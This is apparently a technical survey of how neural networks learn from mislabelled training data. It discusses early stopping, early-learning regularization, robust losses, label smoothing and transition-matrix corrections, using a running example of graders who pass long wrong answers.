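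The networks classified many mislabelled pictures correctly before memorizing their wrong labels. By the end of training, the early layers still grouped these pictures by true class, but the grouping switched abruptly to assigned label in the last few layers. Stephenson and colleagues reset only the last convolutional layer of one network to its weights from an earlier epoch. The network recovered more than 90% of the accuracy of the best early-stopped version, although the three layers after the reset one kept their final weights. Most of what the network needed to classify new pictures had survived, but memorizing the wrong labels had kept it from reaching the output.

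Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested this on a task with an exact rule, clock arithmetic with 113 hours. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced up to about 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the answers are right, and each sum appears once, so the network can't use repeated copies to outweigh the errors. But the wrong answers are spread over 112 possibilities for each sum, so the rule is the only pattern that many examples share.

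The trained networks fitted the wrong answers, and their outputs on new sums were often wrong. But each hidden unit's weights contained a wave that repeated at a regular interval around the clock, much like the known exact solution for a closely related network. Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in each unit and removed the rest of its weights. The reduced network was right on nearly all new sums, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. The removed parts could still reproduce many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on new sums.

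Liu and Lu could extract the rule because they already knew its form. When they kept only the units that seemed most important for the rule, without using its form, accuracy improved much less. The rule and the memorized answers shared the same units. Liu and Lu also found that when every training step used the whole dataset, the networks began fitting wrong answers slightly earlier than right ones, whereas Arpit and colleagues reported the opposite order. The networks were small and the task artificial, though Liu and Lu report similar mixing in a transformer and on handwritten digits.

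These experiments count against simple versions of both views. A network that gives a wrong answer may still have learned the right rule, so copied errors don't prove that it learned only to imitate the labels. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether it learned the rule. Learning the shared pattern first also doesn't ensure that the network will use it when it answers.

### Errors that follow a feature

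A wrong label mostly affects predictions on inputs close to its own example, where closeness depends on the features the network has learned. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the cats "object", so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a network until it fitted every label. It then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its accuracy on other animals barely changed, although no training label identified an image as a cat. Nakkiran and Bansal report similar results for nearly any good architecture trained to fit all its labels.

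The error is partly systematic, because being a cat predicts it, and the network repeated it on new cats at the rate it had seen in training. Taking the majority label among neighbouring cats would have removed it, since 70% of them were labelled correctly. The same applies to graders who pass 40% of long wrong answers. With unlimited data, a network would still rate such answers as bad, but one that fits each mark exactly might pass about 40% of new ones if it behaves like the image classifiers. An error rate below half is therefore less of a safeguard than it seemed, unless training stops before the network fits the individual mistakes.

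The mislabelled cats were still chosen at random from the cats. If evaluators always misjudge a certain kind of input, there are no correct labels on similar inputs to offset the errors. We can't tell what happens then from the fact that random errors cancel out or that a rule survives inside the network. Finding out requires data on the mistakes people actually make.

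## Early stopping and how fast errors are learned

Nakkiran and Bansal trained their network until it fitted every label, and it repeated the labellers' mistake about cats. Early stopping ends training earlier, when the network has learned what the classes look like but has fitted few of the individual mistakes. Engineers also use early stopping when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and when a model learns from rewards, but the reasoning behind it comes from work on wrong labels.

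Arpit and colleagues found that accuracy on new pictures peaks before a network has fitted most of its wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed this process epoch by epoch in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They gave a random wrong label to a share of the MNIST digits and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs.

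| Share of labels wrong | Mislabelled digits the network classified correctly at epoch 5 | Epoch by which it gave half of them their wrong label | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 18 | 97.3%, near epoch 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96% | 20 | 96.5%, near epoch 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94% | 21 | 94.8%, near epoch 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 83% | 23 | 86.3%, near epoch 3 | 20.0% |

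At epoch 5, the network's predictions disagreed with nearly all the wrong labels, even those on pictures in its training set. By epoch 200, it had memorized more than 96% of the wrong labels at every noise level.

### Why shared patterns come first

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that training follows this order under certain assumptions about the data. The inputs form *K* tight clusters, each with a single true class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1 that lie at least δ apart, and the share of wrong labels in each cluster is at most ρ, where ρ ≤ δ/8. Up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can therefore be wrong if there are two classes, at −1 and 1, and about 3% if there are ten evenly spaced classes.

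Li and colleagues consider a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the label. Within a number of steps roughly proportional to *K*, its output for every input in every cluster is closer to the true label than to any other, even for training examples with wrong labels. The weights are then still near their random starting values, at a distance that grows roughly with the square root of *K*.

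To fit a wrong label, a network's weights have to move further from their starting values. Suppose that two pictures from the same cluster are a distance ε apart and that their labels differ by δ because one of them is wrong. To fit both labels, the network has to turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. Li and colleagues prove that its weights must then move a distance of at least about δ/ε, up to a constant, from where they started. In a test on 3,000 MNIST digits, networks moved further from their starting weights when more of the labels were wrong.

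The proof rests on the fact that gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. Let *a* be the full size of one pattern, such as "pictures in this cluster have the label 1", and let *f* be the part of it that the network's outputs already reproduce. While the weights stay near their starting values, each step adds η*s*(*a* − *f*) to *f*, where η is the step size and *s* is the strength of the pattern. The remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 − η*s* at each step, so after *t* steps it is

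$$a - f_t = (1 - \eta s)^t\,(a - f_0)$$

A pattern's strength depends on how many training examples push the weights in the same direction. Two hundred nearly identical pictures with the same label make a pattern about 200 times as strong as a single picture that resembles nothing else. A wrong label on one of the 200 makes a much weaker pattern, because that picture differs only slightly from the others.

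The table shows how much of each pattern a network has learned if it starts from nothing and the step size is 0.1.

| Steps | True pattern, strength 1 | Systematic error, strength 0.5 | Scattered errors, strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 5% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Stopping after 50 steps works very well against the scattered errors but hardly at all against the systematic one. Stopping sooner doesn't help much, because after 22 steps the network has learned 90% of the true pattern but also 68% of the systematic error. Early stopping relies on the network learning errors more slowly than the true pattern, but it learns an error almost as fast when many similar examples share it.

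The strengths in the table are invented, but real data also show a gap between strong and weak patterns. Li and colleagues measured the strengths for a network with about 270,000 weights and 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the 10,000 possible patterns were more than a hundredth as strong as the strongest. The theory treats strengths as fixed, while real networks change their internal features as they learn, but the spread was similar before and after training.

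Li and colleagues' theorem requires each cluster to have few wrong labels, but those labels need not be random. If evaluators mislabel most of a cluster, the theorem no longer applies, and the network would learn the wrong label by the same mechanism, as quickly as it normally learns the right one.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested a milder kind of regular error by changing 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit, so that a mislabelled 3 was always a "4". After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled digits their wrong label, compared with 0.8% when the wrong labels were random. It classified about a fifth of all digits as the next digit, whether or not their own labels were wrong, so it was mostly not memorizing particular pictures. It fitted the individual errors only later.

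Some networks learn wrong labels before true ones, even when the errors are random. Liu and Lu saw this in networks trained on clock arithmetic when each step used the whole dataset, and they found the same order in a three-layer network trained on MNIST. They suggest that a wrongly labelled example can change the weights more than a correctly labelled one at the start of training. The difference in speed was small, but the mechanism above does not predict it.

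### Holding the network to its early answers

Early stopping also ends learning from the correct labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) propose a way to keep training without fitting the wrong ones. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, each example counts in proportion to the difference between the network's probabilities and the label. At first these differences are about the same size for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of training. As the network learns the correct labels, their differences shrink towards zero while those of the wrong labels grow, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even to a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, if the points have almost as many dimensions as there are examples.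 *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar sequence, in which a network first learns the signal that examples share, and then memorization of the mislabelled ones gradually takes over.

Early-learning regularization adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own earlier outputs:

$$L_{\text{ELR}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Big(1 - \sum_c p_{i,c}\,t_{i,c}\Big)$$

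Here *L*_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, *p* is the probability the network gives to class *c* for example *i*, and λ sets the weight of the added term. The target *t* is a running average of the network's past probabilities for that example. At each update the new target is β times the old one plus (1 − β) times the current output, so the target changes slowly when β is close to 1.

Suppose a picture of a dog is mislabelled "airplane", these are the only two classes, and the running average gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. If the network also gives "dog" 0.9, the cross-entropy is 2.30 and the logarithm is −1.71. If it switches to giving "airplane" 0.9, the cross-entropy falls to 0.11, but the logarithm rises to −0.20. With λ = 3, the total loss is −2.84 if the network stays with "dog" and −0.49 if it switches, so keeping the early answer gives the lower loss. For correctly labelled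 pictures, the added term keeps the gradient from fading once the network has learned them.

Liu and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary cross-entropy using the same network for both.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, ordinary loss | Test accuracy, early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% redrawn at random | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% redrawn at random | 53.8% | 73.9% |
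| CIFAR-10 | 40%, depending on the true class | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% redrawn at random | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, depending on the true class | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M | About 38.5%, from real data | 69.1% | 72.9% |

Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels that a program derived from the surrounding text. The gain on Clothing1M was under 4 points, compared with 7 to 31 points at similar error rates with simulated errors. The type of error may not explain all of the difference, because the datasets differ in other ways and the Clothing1M network had already trained on ImageNet. A more elaborate version of the method, with two networks, averaged weights and blended training pictures, reached 74.8% on Clothing1M.

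The method assumes that the network's early answers are mostly right. They could be right in the simulations where label errors depended on the true class, because most pictures of each class still had the correct label. But if a network learned in its first epochs that long answers usually pass, its running averages would contain that error, and the added term would then protect it.

### Choosing when to stop

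Training loss keeps falling as the network fits the wrong labels, so it doesn't show when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on MNIST with random wrong labels. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
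| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best score on 500 held-out digits with noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Label Wave, a method from 2024, needs no held-out data. It tracks how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that number reaches its first minimum. But Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels to choose its settings, so their comparison may slightly overstate its performance.

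A held-out set with wrong labels can replace clean data for choosing when to stop training if the errors are random. If 40% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network with true accuracy *A* will match a share 0.6*A* + 0.044(1 − *A*) of the held-out labels. That share rises and falls with *A*, so the epoch with the best noisy score also has the best true accuracy. In the 40% run, the share was 58% at the best epoch and would have been 41% at the end.

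This fails for systematic errors because the held-out labels contain them too. In the earlier example of the graders who pass long, wrong answers, a network that copied them would score 94% on a validation set they had marked, and one that always gave the true verdict would score 76%. Training until the validation score peaked would therefore let the network learn the graders' mistake. Detecting the mistake would require answers marked by someone who doesn't make it.

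Early stopping also keeps a network from learning some correctly labelled examples. A correctly labelled picture that resembles no other affects training about as strongly as a wrong label on an equally unusual picture, so a network that stops training before it fits the wrong label will usually not have learned the correctly labelled picture either. Feldman's theory predicts the resulting loss of accuracy, and Maini and colleagues observed it when they deleted the pictures that a network learned last. Methods that train only on examples with a low early loss have a related weakness, as Liu and colleagues point out. They tend to select easy examples, from which the network has little left to learn.

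Test error can rise and then fall again in a long run, so the first rise is not always the right place to stop. In grokking, a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its whole training set. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks also did best after fitting all the random labels. In Liu and Lu's runs of 200,000 epochs, test error peaked near the size at which a network could just fit every label, including the wrong ones, and fell again in larger networks. Stronger weight decay moved this peak to larger sizes. Someone who stops early to avoid memorization may therefore stop a large network before its best result, and there is no simple way to know without clean test data.

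### What happens in language models

Pretraining seems to lengthen the time between learning the task and memorizing the errors. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organizations in news articles after shuffling some of the labels. The model learned the task quickly, and its scores then barely changed for several epochs before it began to memorize the wrong labels. This plateau makes the exact stopping point less important, though it shortened as the share of wrong labels grew. With 30% of the labels shuffled, the validation score during the plateau was only 0.9 points lower than with clean labels. A network of the same design without pretraining had no plateau, and an image network pretrained on other pictures began to memorize at once.

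During the plateau, BERT did not learn rare classes or scattered errors. It needed about 25 training examples of a class before it recognized any new examples of it, and about 100 before its score levelled off. On a dataset of biomedical text, it needed nearly 50 before it recognized any.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a similar order in small language models trained from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 the model got the first digit of the true sum right on nearly all of the wrongly labelled problems. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers from the training set, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while remaining accurate on new sums. Du and colleagues don't claim that this order is universal, and mention grokking as an exception.

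*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned three larger models, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with 20% to 40% of the labels reversed. With 20% reversed, all three were still right on 90% to 92% of test reviews. With 40%, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2. The results were erratic in places; for example, Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels reversed than with none. The study reports only final scores, so it doesn't show whether stopping earlier would have prevented the drops in accuracy.

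In all these experiments, researchers assigned the wrong labels at random. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) used the same kind of name-finding task as Tänzer and colleagues, but with real errors made by people and programs. They collected six sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences, from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model, with error rates from 5.5% to 45.6%. For each set they also made a simulated version that had the same rates of confusion between classes but placed the errors on random words. For example, a crowd worker might mark "Swiss" as a location, while the simulation might mark "Grand Prix" as one.

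Merdjanovska and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each version for 100 epochs. With simulated errors, the model's predictions at first matched the correct labels better than the labels it was training on, and it memorized the errors much later. With real errors, its predictions matched the faulty labels better from the start. The same happened with a smaller model, one that had not been pretrained, and one trained on German text. The simulation already matched how often each class was confused with each other class, so the difference probably arises because real mistakes depend on the words and their context, which a model can learn as a pattern.

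Early stopping could therefore help only a little. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Averaged over the six sets, ordinary fine-tuning scored 74.4. Choosing the best epoch using the correct test labels, which nobody could do in practice, raised this to 75.1, while training only on the sentences without errors gave 84.7. Ordinary fine-tuning lasted only ten epochs, so it may already have had some of the benefit of stopping early. But the 100-epoch runs had no early period when the model had learned the task but not the annotators' mistakes.

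## Label smoothing and noise-robust losses, and the errors they assume

Engineers who expect wrong labels can change the loss or the labels themselves instead of stopping training early. These methods have mathematical guarantees, each of which assumes a particular model of how labels go wrong.

### Three models of label noise

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) defines the noise models that most of this work uses. Under symmetric noise, each label is wrong with the same probability *r*, and every wrong class is equally likely. With ten classes and *r* = 0.4, about 60% of the examples in each class have the correct label, and about 4.4% have each of the nine wrong labels.

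Under class-conditional noise, the probability of each labeling mistake depends only on the example's true class. Each entry *Tᵢⱼ* of the transition matrix *T* is the probability that an example of class *i* gets the label *j*, so each row adds up to 1. If annotators label 40% of cats "dog" and make no other mistakes, the row for cats has 0.6 under "cat" and 0.4 under "dog". Every cat has the same 40% chance of being labeled "dog", however much it looks like a dog.

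Under instance-dependent noise, the chances also depend on the input, so each input *x* has its own matrix *T*(*x*). Nakkiran and Bansal's mislabelled cats were a mild case, because the other animals in their class had correct labels. The invented graders who pass 80% of long, wrong answers are a more severe case. If they also marked an equal number of short, wrong answers and failed them all, they would pass 40% of wrong answers overall. A class-conditional matrix would give that rate for every wrong answer, although the true rates are 80% for long ones and zero for short ones.

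### Losses that add up to a constant

Ghosh and colleagues looked for losses that symmetric noise cannot mislead. Let *Lₖ* be the loss that a network's output would have if the label were *k*. They call a loss symmetric if the sum of *Lₖ* over all *K* classes is the same number *C* for every possible output. For an example whose true class is *y*, the average loss under symmetric noise is then

$$(1-r)L_y + \frac{r}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}L_k \;=\; (1-r)L_y + \frac{r}{K-1}(C-L_y) \;=\; \Big(1-\frac{rK}{K-1}\Big)L_y + \frac{rC}{K-1}$$

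The loss with noisy labels is the loss with clean labels multiplied by a fixed factor, plus a constant. With ten classes and *r* = 0.4, the factor is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Noise therefore shrinks the differences in loss between models without changing their order, so the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. This holds as long as the factor is positive. With ten classes, that means fewer than 90% of labels are wrong, since at 90% the right class is no more common than any other.

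Mean absolute error is a symmetric loss, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the label, which counts as 1 for the stated class and 0 for the rest. If the network gives the stated class a probability *p*, the loss is 2 − 2*p*. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum over ten possible labels is always 18. Under cross-entropy, the sum is about 23 for a network that spreads its probability evenly and about 61 for one that gives 99% to a single class and divides the rest evenly. Random labels therefore penalize confident outputs under cross-entropy, though Rolnick and colleagues showed that this need not change the network's top answer.

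When labels for the same kind of input disagree, the two losses are minimized by different outputs. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the network reproduces the labels' proportions, while mean absolute error is lowest when the network gives all its probability to the most common label, as in a majority vote.

The guarantee is weaker for a finite training set, because a network can bring its mean absolute error on that set to zero by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on enough noisy examples finds a nearly optimal classifier, but they assume that the networks have limited VC dimension, and this assumption gives no useful bound for networks that can fit random labels.

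Even so, the loss worked well in their tests. With 60% of MNIST labels wrong at random, a small convolutional network reached 98.0% test accuracy with mean absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 53.3% and 30.8%, and on articles from a news agency, 63.6% and 46.7%.

### What the robust loss costs

Mean absolute error resists wrong labels in practice largely because it gives little weight to examples whose stated label has a low probability under the network. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, show that the gradient of cross-entropy weights each example by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the stated label, so examples with the lowest *p* count most. Mean absolute error weights all examples equally, but because the network converts scores into probabilities,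 an example with a very small *p* then has almost no effect on the score of its stated class.

This also slows learning from correct labels. At the start of training on 100 classes, a network gives every class a probability of about 0.01, so even correctly labelled examples hardly change it. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error, but 39.92% in seven epochs with cross-entropy.

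They propose a loss that lies between the two, generalized cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

As *q* approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*, which is half the mean absolute error. They mostly used *q* = 0.7. The table shows how strongly one example raises the score of its stated class under each loss.

| Probability of the stated class (*p*) | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 | Half of mean absolute error |
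|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Generalized cross-entropy is nearly symmetric. With ten classes and *q* = 0.7, its sum over the classes always lies between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use these limits on the sum to bound how much worse the best model on noisy labels can be than the best on clean ones. They also tried a truncated version, which ignores any example whose labeled class the model gives a probability below 0.5. Nearly every example is below that threshold early in training, so they first trained on the whole dataset, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10.

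Like early stopping, these losses depend on the network learning correct labels first, while it still has low confidence in wrong ones. This assumption fails for errors that the network learns early.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the engineer knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, the training procedure can allow for those errors. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this. One of them, forward correction, multiplies the network's class probabilities by the transition matrix, which contains these confusion rates, to predict the annotators' label. It then compares that prediction with the actual label. For example, annotators might call 40% of cats "dog" but label every dog correctly. If a network gives a picture a 99% probability of being a cat and a 1% probability of being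 a dog, and the label is "dog", the ordinary loss is 4.6. Forward correction predicts the label "dog" with a probability of 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01, or about 0.41, so the loss is only 0.90.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. In this example, a "dog" label counts as usual, but a "cat" label counts as 1.67 times the cat loss minus 0.67 times the dog loss. Averaged over the labels that cats receive, the result is

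$$0.6\,(1.67\,L_{\text{cat}} - 0.67\,L_{\text{dog}}) + 0.4\,L_{\text{dog}} \approx L_{\text{cat}}$$

which is the loss that correct labels would have given. The same arithmetic works for a faulty reward whose error rates are known. Patrini and colleagues prove that both corrections have the same best model as ordinary training on clean labels. Forward correction usually did better in their experiments, perhaps because backward correction can produce negative losses and requires inverting the matrix.

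The proofs again assume unlimited data. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network that can memorize its training set gains nothing from forward correction. In the cat example, the network can still bring the picture's loss to zero by predicting "dog", so memorizing the wrong label remains the best way to lower that loss.

Engineers rarely know the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy labels alone. They train a network without correction, then find a picture that it labels, say, "cat" with very high probability. They assume that this picture is certainly a cat and use the network's probabilities for all the labels as the row for cats. The method assumes that each class has a picture that certainly belongs to it and that the network predicts the probabilities of the noisy labels accurately.

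Zhang and Sabuncu compared these methods on two kinds of error. In the first, 40% of all labels were wrong at random. In the second, 40% of the labels in each affected class were changed to one particular other class. The second kind affected every class in CIFAR-100 but only five of the ten in CIFAR-10, so about 20% of all CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. They measured a deep network's accuracy at the epoch when it scored best on held-out noisy data. Choosing that epoch avoids much of the harm that memorization does to cross-entropy, which may partly explain why mean absolute error did so much worse here than in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues.

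| Loss | CIFAR-10, random errors | CIFAR-100, random errors | CIFAR-10, class-conditional errors | CIFAR-100, class-conditional errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 8.2% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 62.6% | 82.3% | 47.7% |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 85.1% | 54.7% | 88.1% | 70.8% |
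| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 83.3% | 31.1% | 83.6% | 34.4% |

Generalized cross-entropy did well against random errors, but it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with class-conditional errors. Those errors labeled trucks as automobiles and deer as horses, and Zhang and Sabuncu think the similarity between the classes led the network to trust the wrong labels. Correcting the loss with the true noise matrix helped a lot in that setting, but using an estimated matrix was worse than no correction on CIFAR-100. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still gives dependence on accurate noise estimates as the main weakness of loss correction.

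### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the labels instead of the loss. With a smoothing rate *s* and *K* classes, the stated class gets a target of 1 − *s* + *s*/*K* and every other class gets *s*/*K*. For ten classes and *s* = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so a network that fits them exactly never becomes certain of any label.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, noticed that this looks like the opposite of loss correction. Write *a* for *rK*/(*K* − 1). For a stated label *y*, the smoothed loss and the backward-corrected loss under symmetric noise are

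$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-s)\,L_y + \frac{s}{K}\sum_k L_k \qquad\qquad L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{1-a}\Big(L_y - \frac{a}{K}\sum_k L_k\Big)$$

Label smoothing adds the average loss over all classes, while backward correction subtracts it. For a symmetric loss, this average is constant, so neither method changes the best model. For cross-entropy, smoothing has the same effect on average as replacing a share *s* of the labels with random ones, so using it on labels that are already partly random seems counterintuitive.

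Label smoothing still helped when Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and trained a 32-layer network. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, the network classified 53.0% of the mislabelled training pictures correctly, up from 39.9% without smoothing, and gave 8.3% of them their wrong label, down from 17.9%. They attribute this to smoothing acting as a regularizer, similar to weight decay. Since even the unsmoothed network fitted fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels, the experiment doesn't show whether smoothing would stop a network that could fit them all from doing so. On ImageNet, smoothing raised test accuracy only from 70.9% to 71.6% at best, while forward correction reached 73.4%.

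At higher noise levels, smoothing can do harm. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allow the rate to be negative, which raises the target for the stated class above 1 and lowers the others below 0. If *s*\* is the best rate on clean labels, they prove that the best rate under symmetric noise is

$$s_{\text{best}} = \frac{(K-1)\,s^{*} - K r}{(K-1) - K r}$$

For ten classes and *s*\* = 0.1, this rate is about 0.05 when 5% of the labels are wrong, zero at 9%, and −0.62 at 40%. Random errors already smooth the labels, and at 40% they smooth them too much, so a negative rate is needed to undo some of the smoothing. With *s*\* = 0, the formula gives the same loss as backward correction.

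The table shows their results on the CIFAR datasets, using the best of several rates in each column. They tried twice as many negative rates as positive ones and chose the best on the test set, so the comparison is slightly biased towards negative rates.

| Dataset and errors | No smoothing | Best positive rate (0.4 to 0.8) | Best negative rate (−0.4 to −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
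| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% class-conditional | 88.3% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Ordinary label smoothing did worse than no smoothing only on CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels wrong. On CIFAR-100 it still helped, though less than negative smoothing did. Negative smoothing often needed a warm-up with ordinary training, so that the network would become more confident in patterns it had already learned. In a separate comparison by Wei and colleagues, early-learning regularization beat both kinds of smoothing at every noise level.

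### When most labels are wrong in the same way

Patrini and colleagues tested what happens when a class receives a particular wrong label more often than the right one. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. They relabelled 60% of each class as the next one in its group, so 60% of beavers became "dolphin" and 60% of whales became "beaver". A 44-layer network trained on these labels with cross-entropy reached 17.1% test accuracy, compared with 68.5% when trained on clean labels. The unhinged loss, which is equivalent to mean absolute error for such networks, reached 14.5%. Forward correction reached 68.4% with the true noise matrix but only 15.9% with an estimated one.

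The training pictures and labels were the same in all these runs, so the difference between 68.4% and 15.9% came entirely from the matrix. More pictures would not have solved the problem here, although Patrini and colleagues suggest that their estimator struggled on CIFAR-100 because each class has few. Beavers are the pictures most likely to be labelled "dolphin", with 60% of them carrying that label, compared with 40% of dolphins. The estimator would therefore use a beaver as its perfect example of a dolphin, and its estimate would be that annotators label dolphins correctly 60% of the time. The labels would be the same if the beavers were dolphins and annotators called 40% of them "beaver".

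Training can succeed even when most of a class's labels are wrong. In the CIFAR-10 version, 60% of trucks were labelled "automobile", but no automobiles were labelled "truck". The pictures most likely to be labelled "truck" were therefore still trucks, and the estimator could find them. With a 32-layer network, forward correction reached 77.6% accuracy using the estimated matrix, compared with 53.6% for cross-entropy and 87.6% using the true matrix. Cat and dog labels were swapped for each other, as in the CIFAR-100 circle, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The estimator worked for trucks because the data met two assumptions, that real trucks were present and that every automobile had the same chance of a wrong label.

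No such assumption helps with the graders' errors. The table shows the probability of "good" that each method would give to a long, wrong answer, given unlimited marks from the graders. Forward correction uses the class-conditional matrix, in which graders pass 40% of wrong answers.

| Method | Probability of "good" for a long, wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, rate 0.2 | 0.74 |
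| Negative smoothing, rate −0.5 | 0.95 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, *q* = 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 |
| Forward correction, class-conditional matrix | 0.67 |

Every method rates the answer as good. The noise-robust losses give the most confident ratings because they treat the correct marks, which are the minority, as noise. Forward correction with the right matrix for long answers would give the answer zero probability of being good, but choosing that matrix requires knowing that graders pass 80% of long, wrong answers.

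The graders' error rate can't be determined from the marks alone. If graders pass four fifths of one kind of answer, those answers could be good, with a fifth wrongly failed, or bad, with four fifths wrongly passed. Any loss depends only on the network's outputs and the marks, so training would produce the same network in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them. With two classes, each kind of input provides one observable number, the share of "good" marks, while the true answer and the two error rates are all unknown. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Here the truth is not identifiable without an assumption about the errors or information from outside the marks.

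### Errors that depend on the input

The guarantees for instance-dependent noise rely on assumptions that rule out cases like the graders. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss tolerates an error rate that varies from input to input if the wrong labels are spread evenly and every input has a rate below (*K* − 1)/*K*. With two classes, this means that fewer than half the labels can be wrong for any kind of input. The proof also requires that some model have zero loss on clean data. If none does, the best model on noisy labels can have a higher clean loss than the best possible model, by a factor that depends on the highest error rate. With ten classes and a highest rate of 80%, its clean loss can be up to nine times as high.

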